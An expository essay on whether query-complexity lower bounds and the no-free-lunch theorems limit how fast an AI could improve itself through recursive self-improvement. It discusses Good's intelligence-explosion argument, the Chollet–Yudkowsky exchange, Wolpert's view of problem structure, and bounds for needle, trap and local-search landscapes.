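# Query complexity lower bounds as limits on recursive self-improvement

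## Searching for a better AI as a series of tests

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI produces a better AI, which is in turn better at producing the next. Query complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, is the study of how many questions a searcher must ask to find what it wants when it can learn about the problem only from the answers. The theory is relevant to self-improvement because nobody can reliably tell from a blueprint how good an AI design will be, so a person or machine has to build the candidate and measure it. If a theorem sets a minimum number of measurements, and each measurement takes time, then the theorem also limits how fast an AI can improve itself, at least in the situations it covers.

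### The intelligence explosion argument

The best-known argument for rapid self-improvement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement more modestly, as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet", Anthropic added, though it thought this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

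The argument concerns whether a machine can design a better machine, not how long it would take, which might be an afternoon or a century. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) pointed out that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, and that defenders of an explosion usually have something much faster in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. The step from "can design machines" to "can design better machines" does not establish that growth would be this fast. Thorstad thinks growth is more likely to slow because good ideas become harder to find, much as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone.

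Good wrote that people would find the right parameters for the first ultraintelligent machine, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He declined to guess about the machines after that one. His essay therefore leaves open whether a sufficiently clever designer could do without most of the experiments, a question that mathematics can partly answer.

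### Designs, scores and a searcher

If an AI design involves 40 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain kind of layer or whether to filter the training data by a certain rule, there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, candidate designs. Each candidate has a score, for example its result on a benchmark after training. The landscape is the function that assigns a score to every design. A query is one test of one candidate, and the oracle is whatever returns the answer.

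*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) describes the searcher in a form general enough to cover every method of this kind. The searcher picks a first design, perhaps at random, and learns its score. It can then use the full record of designs tried and scores received in any way to choose each later design. The count of tests stops when the searcher first tests a best design, whether or not it identifies that design as one. If the searcher makes no random choices, its whole strategy can be drawn as a tree. The root is the first test, and each possible score has a branch leading to the test the searcher would run next.

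In real AI research, training runs return noisy scores, and a developer would be content with any design that beats the current one. Neither difference weakens the model much. A searcher that receives exact scores could add the noise itself, so a minimum number of tests that holds for exact scores also holds for noisy ones. And we can stop counting tests at the first design that reaches a chosen standard, though reaching a low standard may take far fewer tests.

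How the searcher may learn about the problem matters more. In black-box search, the searcher is told what class of landscapes it faces but can learn which one only through queries. With white-box access, it can inspect the problem itself. For example, the travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A white-box method can read the table of distances between cities, while a black-box method can rely on such a table existing but can only propose whole tours and receive their lengths. For AI design, white-box access would mean reading a candidate's code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each weight.

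### The definition of query complexity

Carola Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, a survey of the field, writes the query complexity of a class of landscapes $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$\inf_{A}\ \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[T(A,f)].$$

Here $A$ is a searcher, $f$ is a landscape, and $T(A,f)$ is the number of tests $A$ runs on $f$ up to and including its first test of a best design. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the searcher's random choices. "Inf" and "sup" mean roughly "smallest" and "largest". For each possible searcher, we take the largest average number of tests it needs on any landscape in the class. The formula gives the smallest of these averages.

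Query complexity is defined by first fixing the searcher and then finding the landscape that suits it worst. If the order were reversed, the answer would always be one test, since for any single landscape some searcher happens to begin with the best design. Doerr makes the same point about classes with one member, whose query complexity is one however rugged the landscape. Query complexity therefore measures what the searcher does not know about the landscape. A searcher that knew the true landscape was one of nine it could write down in full would need at most five tests on average, because it could try the best design for each landscape in random order.

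To prove an upper bound, it is enough to describe one searcher that succeeds within that many tests. Testing all designs in random order without repeats takes $(|S|+1)/2$ tests on average, where $|S|$ is the number of designs. For the 40 choices, that is about 550 billion tests. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every searcher, including those nobody has thought of.

The upper and lower bounds are equal for needle functions, which are landscapes in which one design scores 1 and all others score 0. Droste and colleagues proved that when the needle could be anywhere, no searcher does better than testing designs in random order. Their proof uses a result that Andrew Yao published in 1977. For any given odds on which landscape turns up, the best searcher without random choices needs some average number of tests. Yao showed that no searcher, random or not, has a better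 worst case than that average. If every design is equally likely to be the needle, then after $m$ failures each of the $|S|-m$ remaining designs is still equally likely, so the record of failures gives no reason to prefer any of them. The best searcher therefore needs $(|S|+1)/2$ tests on average.

Yao's principle turns an average-case lower bound into a worst-case one, but the converse doesn't hold. Even if the worst case requires at least 550 billion tests, every landscape that engineers meet could be easy. An average-case bound is more informative, but only under the probabilities it assumes. If every possible landscape is equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods perform equally well on average. Applying that result to AI requires a separate argument that the landscape of AI designs resembles one drawn at random from all possible landscapes.

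### Unlimited thinking, limited testing

These bounds apply even to a superintelligence, because the definition takes the smallest value over all possible searchers and counts only their tests, not their computation. Doerr lets the searcher spend arbitrary time between tests, and notes that this makes the lower bounds very general, because any restriction on memory or method can only increase the number of tests. If an ultraintelligent machine knows only that one of 1.1 trillion designs works, and can only test them, it should expect to need as many tests as a person working through a list of the designs in random order. It could need fewer if it knew more about the class of landscapes or had white-box access.

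Counting only tests also leaves out computation, and some problems need few tests but a great deal of computation. Suppose that the 40 choices are optional features, that any two features either work together or ruin the training run, and that a design scores the number of its features if all of them are compatible and 0 otherwise. This is the maximum clique problem, which Droste and colleagues use as their example. The searcher can find every conflict by testing each of the 780 pairs separately. It then computes the largest compatible set without further tests and submits that set as test 781.

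So searching 1.1 trillion designs can take 550 billion tests or 781, and the number of designs alone is a poor guide to the number of tests. But choosing the design for test 781 means solving maximum clique, which is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew only as a polynomial in the number of features would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no one has found such a method. With 40 features, a computer can check every combination. With several thousand, there would still be only millions of tests, but the calculation could become infeasible, so a low query count doesn't guarantee fast self-improvement.

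### Proved bounds and hardness hypotheses

Most claims that a problem is hard to compute rest on an unproved assumption, such as that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Droste and colleagues stress that their lower bounds need no such assumption. This is because, as long as two landscapes fit all the answers so far and have different best designs, no amount of reasoning can tell which is the true one.

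Assumptions about how hard a problem is can turn out to be false, as two did in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points of a network with $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps. For decades nobody had substantially beaten them, and theorists had adopted the hypotheses that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results in the proof checker Lean. The algorithms have no practical benefit for now, because for 3SUM on a billion numbers the lower exponent would save less than 2 per cent of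 the steps, and enormous constant factors outweigh that saving. But the hypotheses ruled out any saving in the exponent, and theorists had inferred the hardness of many other problems from them.

A lower bound on queries cannot fall in this way, but it can cover less than people hoped, as 3SUM also shows. Theorists had proved that a method needs on the order of $n^2$ queries if each query may test only whether some weighted sum of three of the numbers is positive, negative or zero. That theorem still holds, but if each query may involve six of the numbers, on the order of $n \log^2 n$ queries are enough, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall. Their own algorithm for whole numbers also works outside the three-number model. The $n^2$ theorem therefore limits only methods confined to three-number queries, and this was already clear long before October. Similarly, a proved lower bound for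 AI design applies to real researchers, human or artificial, only if they are confined to the queries it allows, so one has to check whether they are.

### Three ways to speed up the search

A better AI could speed up its own improvement by choosing its tests better, using less compute on each one, or getting more information from each one. All three appear in the dispute over whether self-improvement would stall for lack of computing power. Sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical, so progress requires experiments, which take compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, presents this argument and replies that abundant AI labour could produce much better ideas for what to try, run experiments at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early, and design more informative ones.

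When people speak of greater intelligence, they usually mean choosing tests better. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which intelligence does only this. With probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, which succeeds with probability $r$. Its chance of a productive test is therefore $\beta + (1-\beta)r$. If one idea in a hundred is productive, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ succeeds on 90.1 per cent of its tests and an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ on 10.9 per cent, so the more intelligent agent is about 8.3 times faster. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches an upper limit of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or ninefold. In Luuk's simulations of these two agents, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

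The ceiling follows almost directly from the set-up. A searcher that already picks well one time in ten can improve at most tenfold, while one that picks well one time in a thousand can improve up to a thousandfold. The ceiling therefore depends on how good present-day researchers are, which the model does not estimate. The model also assumes that a clever agent can recognise the best idea before testing it. In black-box search, that ability has to come from earlier answers or prior knowledge of the landscape.

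Faster tests shorten a search without reducing the number of queries. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one. AI developers have a strong reason to seek such savings. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over periods in 2024 and 2025. Only part of the rest was spent on testing, because it covered synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments at various scales.

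Forethought adds that the savings compound, because an AI algorithm that becomes twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same hardware. How much this helps depends on the number of tests. At one hour per test, the 781 tests of the compatibility problem take about a month, and a thousandfold saving cuts that to 47 minutes. A needle search among the same designs would take some 63 million years on average, and still 63,000 years with the same saving. Small-scale experiments are also limited because they query the small model's landscape, which is useful only so far as the large model's landscape has a similar shape.

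Getting more information from each test can lower the number of queries needed. If any of the $|S|$ designs could be the single best one and each test can return at most $k$ different answers, Doerr's lower bound on the number of tests is $\log_k |S|$, rounded up, minus one. The 40-choice problem therefore needs at least 39 tests if each returns only pass or fail, but the bound drops to 3 if each returns one of 1,024 distinguishable scores. The number of tests actually needed can be much higher than the bound. In a needle search, each test also has two possible answers, but nearly every test returns 0, which the searcher could have guessed, so most tests provide little information.

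The kind of information an oracle returns can matter more than how finely it grades. Droste and colleagues studied the task of finding the shortest routes from one starting point to every other point in a network, which is easy with a map. A black-box searcher proposes a complete set of routes and learns only their total length. If every road outside the right set has infinite length, all wrong proposals get the same answer, and the problem becomes a needle search with the largest possible query complexity. When they treated the task as having several objectives instead of a single total, the query complexity became linear, so a network twice as large needs only about twice as many tests. An AI laboratory faces a similar choice when it decides whether a test should return one benchmark total or separate results for each task.

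## No-free-lunch theorems and the argument drawn from them

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two searchers perform equally well when averaged over all possible landscapes. So if a searcher knows nothing about a landscape, no method of choosing tests is better than any other. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used this result to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about whether its assumptions apply to the search for better AI.

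### A proof with three designs

Wolpert and Macready assume finitely many designs and possible scores. The searcher never tests the same design twice, and its performance depends only on the scores it receives and their order, so running time does not count.

Suppose there are three designs, X, Y and Z, and each scores 0 or 1. That gives $2^3 = 8$ possible landscapes. One searcher always tests X, then Y, then Z. An adaptive searcher starts with Y, then tests Z if Y scored 1 or X if Y scored 0, and tests the remaining design last.

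| Scores of X, Y, Z | Scores in the order the fixed searcher receives them | Scores in the order the adaptive searcher receives them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

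The two searchers perform differently on particular landscapes, but both receive each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Anything we calculate from the sequences therefore has the same average for both. For example, each searcher needs 1.5 tests on average to reach a best design.

This works for any searcher. A searcher that makes no random choices always starts with the same design, and the scores it receives settle every later choice. If two landscapes gave it the same full sequence of scores, it would have tested the same designs in the same order and found the same score for each, so the two landscapes would be identical. Eight different landscapes must therefore produce eight different sequences, and only eight exist. With $N$ designs and $k$ possible scores there are $k^N$ landscapes and $k^N$ sequences, and the argument is unchanged. A searcher that makes random choices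 is a random mixture of searchers that don't, so it has the same average too. In symbols,

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}\,[\Phi \mid f, m, A]$$

is the same for every searcher $A$, where the sum runs over all landscapes $f$, $m$ is the number of tests and $\Phi$ is any measure of performance calculated from the scores.

The table also shows why a cleverer search doesn't help. If X scores 1, four landscapes remain possible, and Y scores 1 in two of them, the same proportion as before the test. Averaged over all landscapes, past answers carry no information about untested designs.

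Hill climbing tests every design one small change away from the current one and moves to the best of them, while hill descending moves to the worst. Wolpert and Macready point out that, under the theorems, the two methods are equally good at finding high scores on average over all landscapes, although one would expect climbing to win. In most of those landscapes the scores follow no pattern, so the neighbours of a good design are no better on average than the neighbours of a bad one.

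### The exact conditions

All searchers can tie even when the set of landscapes does not include every possible one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) states two later theorems that give the exact conditions. In one, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all landscapes in a set are equally likely, all searchers tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a landscape's scores among the designs always produces a landscape in the set.

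The three needle functions on X, Y and Z form a closed set, and every searcher needs two tests on average to find the needle. If we rule out a needle at Z, the two remaining functions do not form a closed set. A searcher that starts with X and Y then needs 1.5 tests on average, while one that starts with Z needs 2.5.

Igel and Toussaint extended the result to landscapes that are not equally likely. The histogram of a landscape is the number of designs that receive each score. All searchers tie if and only if any two landscapes with the same histogram have the same probability. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that exactly one of our three designs is good and a 10 per cent chance that exactly two are, with no hint about which. These odds are far from uniform over the eight landscapes, but every searcher still needs about 1.93 tests on average. The condition requires all arrangements of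 a given number of good designs to be equally likely, but it doesn't restrict how likely each number is.

Two searchers can tie on average even if one wins most of the time, because many small wins can balance a few large losses. Suppose one searcher looks for the needle in the order X, Y, Z and another in the order Z, X, Y. The first wins by one test if the needle is at X or Y, and the second wins by two tests if it is at Z. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, one participant took the theorem to mean that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on most problems, but the theorem does not imply this.

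*Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) cites a result that realistic sets of problems are very unlikely to be closed under permutation, as these conditions require. The miniature example gives some idea why. For each histogram, a closed set must contain all the landscapes with that histogram or none of them. With three designs there are four histograms, so only 15 of the 255 possible nonempty sets of landscapes are closed. With four designs, only 31 of 65,535 are. But this count treats every set of landscapes as equally plausible, which is close to the assumption that critics of the theorem reject.

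In the travelling-salesman problem, two round trips that share most of their roads tend to have similar lengths. If we shuffled the lengths among the trips, the result would almost never match any table of distances, so the problem fails the no-free-lunch condition that every such shuffle must also be a possible case. AI design fails this condition in the same way if designs that share most of their choices tend to get similar scores.

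A search can still be hard when the set of functions fails the condition. In the earlier example with 40 yes-or-no choices, suppose we learn that one of the 1.1 trillion designs is not the needle. The set of possible needle functions is then no longer closed, so searchers can differ, but the best searcher saves only one test compared with a searcher that starts with the excluded design. When a set is not closed, the theorem guarantees only that at least two searchers will differ on at least one measure, as Marshall and Hinton note, and the difference may be too small to matter.

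### What chance can achieve

Since all searchers perform equally well on average over the needle functions, testing the $N$ designs in a fixed order is as good as any other method. This takes an average of $(N+1)/2$ tests, or about 550 billion in the 40-choice example, which matches Droste and colleagues' theorem.

Finding a design that is merely good can take far fewer tests than finding the best one. A random test misses the top 1 per cent of designs with probability 0.99, so $n$ random tests all miss with probability $0.99^n$, which first drops below 1 per cent at $n = 459$. That means 459 random tests are enough to find a design in the top 1 per cent with 99 per cent probability. This figure does not depend on the size of the space, so it is the same for 40 choices as for 400. Wolpert and Macready propose this kind of calculation as a benchmark that any method should beat before anyone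 concludes that it suits the problem.

If $K$ of the $N$ designs are good enough and nothing is known about where they are, any searcher needs $(N+1)/(K+1)$ tests on average to find one. With $N$ at about 1.1 trillion, that is 550 billion tests when $K = 1$ and about 100 when $K$ is 1 per cent of $N$. Under the theorem's conditions, no search method does better on average than random search, but random search is fast when good designs are common, and the theorem does not imply that they are rare.

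A design in the top 1 per cent may also be useless. On a needle function, almost all such designs score 0. A developer who already has a good system gains nothing from a design that is only in the top 1 per cent. If the current system beats all but one in a million designs, a random searcher needs about a million tests on average to find a better one, and that number grows with each success because fewer better designs remain.

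If no scores tie and their positions are random, test number $i$ sets a new record with probability $1/i$. A searcher that tested all 1.1 trillion designs would therefore set about 28 records on average, counting its first design. About half would come in the first million tests, and the others would take the rest of the search. Under the theorem's conditions, the same is true of a superintelligence. If those conditions described AI design, they would rule out rapid self-improvement through testing, unless the resources needed per test fell at an enormous rate.

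### Chollet's argument

Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made his case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that AI could improve itself rapidly, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet writes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. As evidence he says that Go programs are specialised in Go, octopuses in being octopuses and humans in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body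 might not survive more than a few days. On this view, intelligence depends so closely on a body, an environment and an upbringing that improving the brain alone cannot raise it without limit, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not by itself raise the factory's output.

The essay also argues, for instance, that bottlenecks slow every self-improving system and that science has progressed at a steady pace despite growing resources. The validity of these arguments doesn't depend on the theorem.

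In a remark that MIRI reproduces, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it means only that nothing beats brute force on a random problem. He wrote that drawing useful conclusions about the limits of AI from it was "not a promising sign".

Aaronson objects to the words "all possible problems". Chollet's argument works only if "general" means better than chance when every conceivable landscape counts equally. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to surpass humans at the intellectual activities humans engage in. A machine could do that and still, like humans, do no better than chance on an unstructured landscape.

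### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky explained the same objection with the example of someone predicting flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. In the no-free-lunch situation, every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, so past flips give no information about the next one. The chance of heads is still one half even after a thousand heads in a row.

Now suppose instead that the coin has some fixed frequency of heads, and that every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

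$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a 1 in 6 chance, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two thirds. The rule uses no prior knowledge of this particular coin. A forecaster who knew beforehand that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time would predict better at first, but within a couple of hundred flips the rule predicts nearly as well. It would do just as well on a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time.

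Laplace's rule can assign more probability to some sequences only by assigning less to others, and on a fair coin it does worse than a constant guess of one half. Yudkowsky thinks this loss is small, and we can check this for a thousand flips. The constant guess gives every sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$. Laplace's rule gives a thousand heads a probability of 1 in 1,001, which is about $10^{298}$ times higher. It makes any particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails about 25 times less probable than the constant guess does. The rule's possible loss on a fair coin is therefore much smaller than its possible gain on a heavily biased one.

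The same reasoning applies to search. Suppose an AI developer has tested 100 designs from each of two families, and 60 from the first and 5 from the second beat the current system. By Laplace's rule, the next untested design has a 60 per cent chance of success if it comes from the first family and 6 per cent if it comes from the second. If all landscapes were equally likely, the results so far would be irrelevant and both chances would be the same.

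Yudkowsky then ranks predictors by generality. A rule that always predicts 73 per cent suits one kind of coin. Laplace's rule suits any coin with a fixed bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can fully carry out, would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. None of these is general in Chollet's sense, but each handles a wider range of environments than the one before. Humans can work on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do so, because past experience is still a guide to the future there.

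This is enough to refute the inference from the theorem to "there is no general intelligence" in any sense that matters for self-improvement, but it is weaker support for the claim that self-improvement would be fast. Yudkowsky grants that any general learner needs some experience of a specific problem, but argues that it need not be much. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules and a computer can play a game with very little computation, so the three days reflect how little computation each game took at least as much as how few games were needed. Training a large AI model to find out how good its design is takes far more computation than playing a game of Go.

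### Wolpert's warning about structure

Yudkowsky's reply depends on our universe being structured, which Wolpert regards as a starting point at most. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. He and Macready used that distribution as a tool for comparing searchers. His main lesson is that a searcher that does better than chance on some landscapes must do correspondingly worse on the rest, so any claim that a method works well is a claim about the problems it will be applied to.

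He expresses this with a formula for expected performance:

$$\sum_f P(f)\;\mathbb{E}\,[\Phi \mid f, m, A].$$

Here $P(f)$, a property of the world, is the probability that landscape $f$ is the true one. The other factor describes how well searcher $A$ does on that landscape. The sum is large only if the searcher does well on the likely landscapes. Wolpert calls such a searcher aligned with $P(f)$.

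Knowing only that $P(f)$ is not uniform doesn't help. Suppose that one of our three designs has an 80 per cent chance of being the needle and the others have 10 per cent each. A searcher that tests the likely design first needs 1.3 tests on average, and one that tests it last needs 2.7. If we know that one design is favoured but have no idea which, we can do no better than pick an order at random, which takes two tests on average, the same as with no structure at all. Wolpert proves more generally that all searchers still perform equally well when we average evenly over all possible probability distributions.

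An even average over distributions seems as arbitrary as an even average over landscapes. Even so, Wolpert's requirement still applies: anyone who appeals to structure must say what the structure is and why a given searcher would exploit it. Laplace's rule meets this requirement for coins because it assumes a fixed frequency of heads. For AI design, the claim that similar designs get similar scores would meet it if it were true, but the claim that the universe is not random does not. A general preference for simple landscapes might also meet it. Everitt and colleagues show that such a preference is enough for some searchers to outperform others on average, though they find the advantage limited.

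Wolpert argues that learning the structure from experience also requires an assumption. He illustrates this with two scientists who have the same list of learning methods. One uses cross-validation, testing each method on data she has held back and adopting the one with the fewest errors. The other runs the same tests but adopts the method with the most errors. Averaged over all possible worlds, their predictions on new cases are equally good. Everyone would choose the first policy, but Wolpert argues that this preference depends on an assumption about the world that everyone believes and nobody has managed to write down.

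Wolpert traces the theorems back to David Hume's doubts about inferring the future from the past. Those doubts apply to far more than self-improving AI, since anyone who accepted the uniform distribution would have no reason to trust any experiment. The theorems also apply to human researchers, who have still made better AI systems by testing ideas and keeping those that work. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly replies that the theorems haven't stopped humans from exploiting the structure of the universe in research, so they won't stop machines.

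### What remains of the point about specialisation

Chollet later acknowledged, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that the theorem averages over a uniform distribution of problems and that the tasks relevant to our universe do not fit it. He still holds that human intelligence is specialised, but now mostly on the evidence of what people can and cannot do. People find near-optimal solutions to small travelling-salesman puzzles laid out on a plane. When asked for the longest route instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at two-dimensional puzzles, worse in three dimensions and nearly helpless in four. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. He also allows that people might build systems that generalise better than humans do.

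In a new version of the argument, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite the theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover every computable task. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Wolpert and Macready proved a different claim, which does not involve energy. The energy claim also assumes that each task needs its own share. If learning one task helps with another, as learning algebra helps with physics, the shares overlap and the conclusion weakens.

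Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had already argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the theorem sets a practical limit for any finite system but called brains "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems because their time and memory are finite. Both claims can be true, since that fraction may include nearly every problem that anyone cares about.

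None of this supports Chollet's original conclusion. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialised AI because they expect it to become superhuman. Their favourite example is chess, where ordinary computers beat Magnus Carlsen, who they say is widely regarded as the greatest player ever. For recursive self-improvement, an AI only has to be good at designing AI. That is a single class of landscapes, and the theorem doesn't prevent an AI from specialising in it. If human intelligence is specialised for survival, as Chollet believes, then AI design is probably not among the tasks it suits best, and a machine built for that task might be able to do much better.

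His point about specialisation leaves one difficulty for self-improvement. A searcher is skilled because it fits the landscapes it has learned from, and it can lose that skill when the problem changes. Human skill at finding short routes, for example, vanishes when the goal is the longest route. An AI that was very good at improving today's models might likewise lose much of its advantage once the best designs no longer resembled them. It would then need tests to learn the new landscape, and the no-free-lunch theorems give no estimate of how many.

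## How many tests different kinds of landscape require

When a landscape has some structure, the kind of structure determines how many tests a search needs. With 40 yes-or-no choices, the best searcher may need 550 billion tests or only 41, depending on how much each result reveals about untested designs.

A landscape with few peaks can still be hard to search. Droste and colleagues analyse a "trap" in which a design scores one point for each of 40 possible features it includes, except for one secret design that scores 80. Hill climbing leads to the design with all 40 features, which scores 40. This landscape has at most two peaks, but finding the secret design takes about 550 billion tests on average, the same as finding a needle. The searcher already knows the rule that determines all the other scores, so those scores give no hint about where the secret design is.

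### Settling for a local optimum

A developer may be content with a local optimum, a design that no single small change improves. If the design is a set of yes-or-no choices, a small change means switching one of them. *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (Brânzei, Panageas and Paparas, 2026) gives tuning a neural network's training settings as an example of this kind of search, where each test means training a network for hours or days.

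Even this easier goal can take many tests. Zhang proved in *New upper and lower bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search* that the best searcher needs on the order of $\sqrt{n}\cdot 2^{n/2}$ tests on the hardest landscape with $n$ yes-or-no choices. For $n = 40$ that is about 6.6 million, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Adding two choices roughly doubles the number.

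The best known method, which David Aldous analysed in 1983, combines random testing with hill climbing. The searcher tests 6.6 million random designs and keeps the best one. On average, about 166,000 of the 1.1 trillion designs score higher. The searcher then tests all 40 neighbours of the current design, moves to the best, and repeats until no neighbour is better. Each move reaches a higher-scoring design, so the climb takes at most about 166,000 moves on average, or 6.6 million further tests. With fewer random tests the climb could be longer, and with more of them the extra sampling would use more tests than it saved.

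Aldous also showed why no searcher can do much better, and *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments* explains his argument. A random walk starts from a randomly chosen design and switches one randomly chosen feature at each step. Each design's score depends on when the walk first reaches it, with earlier visits scoring higher. Only the starting design is a local optimum, because the walk reached every other design from a neighbour with a higher score. The walk's position soon becomes almost independent of where it began, so a searcher that has found only designs from late in the walk has almost no information about where the start is. It can test designs at random until it hits one of the million or so from the first $2^{20}$ steps, which happens about once in a million tries, or it can follow the walk back one step at a time.

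Aaronson proved a lower bound of order $2^{n/2}/n^2$ with a simpler method, and Zhang later raised it to match Aldous's upper bound. The two formulas differ by a polynomial factor, which is small compared with the exponential factor when $n$ is large. But at $n = 40$, Aaronson's formula gives 655 and Zhang's gives 6.6 million, so we should be careful about applying such bounds to problems of moderate size.

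The hard landscapes are also very unusual. If all scores were random and unrelated, any given design would beat its 40 neighbours with probability 1 in 41. A searcher that tested random designs together with their neighbours would find a local optimum within about 1,700 tests on average. A hard landscape requires 6.6 million tests only because it contains an extremely long chain of small improvements. Aaronson asks why such chains almost never occur in real problems, and writes, "We do not know a good answer to this."

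### One peak at the end of a long path

Aldous's landscapes have only one peak, so his argument also shows that a search can be hard even when there are no false peaks to get stuck on. The difficulty depends on how long the way up can be, which depends partly on how many different scores the landscape has.

Suppose every design except the best has a neighbour with a higher score, and only $b$ different scores occur. A hill climber that tests random neighbours needs at most 40 tests on average to find an improvement, and it can improve at most $b-1$ times. A benchmark reported to a tenth of a percentage point has about 1,000 possible scores, so the climb takes at most about 40,000 tests on average. In general, the upper bound is of order $nb$.

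To prove a lower bound, Droste and colleagues build a landscape in which adding features raises the score until the design includes all of them. A long, random path starts there, and each step along it raises the score by one point. The path fills so little of the space that the searcher can rarely guess a point far ahead and must follow the path nearly step by step. The resulting bound is of order $b/\log^2 b$, provided that $b$ grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of choices, and they conjecture that the true figure is nearer to $nb$. Doerr notes that a large gap between bounds can mean either that a better method exists or that the problem is harder than the lower bound suggests.

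Coarser scores do not always make a search easier. Rounding can give a design and all its neighbours the same score, leaving the climber no basis for choosing a direction, even if the unrounded landscape has one peak.

The number of directions in which a design can change also matters. If the same 1.1 trillion designs were settings of a single dial, a searcher could test two adjacent settings in the middle and keep the half containing the higher-scoring one. That half must contain a local optimum, and repeating the step about 40 times would find one in roughly 80 tests. With 40 separate choices, no similarly small set of tests divides the space in half.

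### Smooth landscapes

Many design decisions are continuous, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. We can treat each one as a dial that runs from 0 to 1. A natural assumption is that the landscape has a bounded slope, which means that moving every dial by at most $\delta$ changes the score by at most $L\delta$, for some known number $L$. Testing one design then also limits what the score of every nearby design can be.

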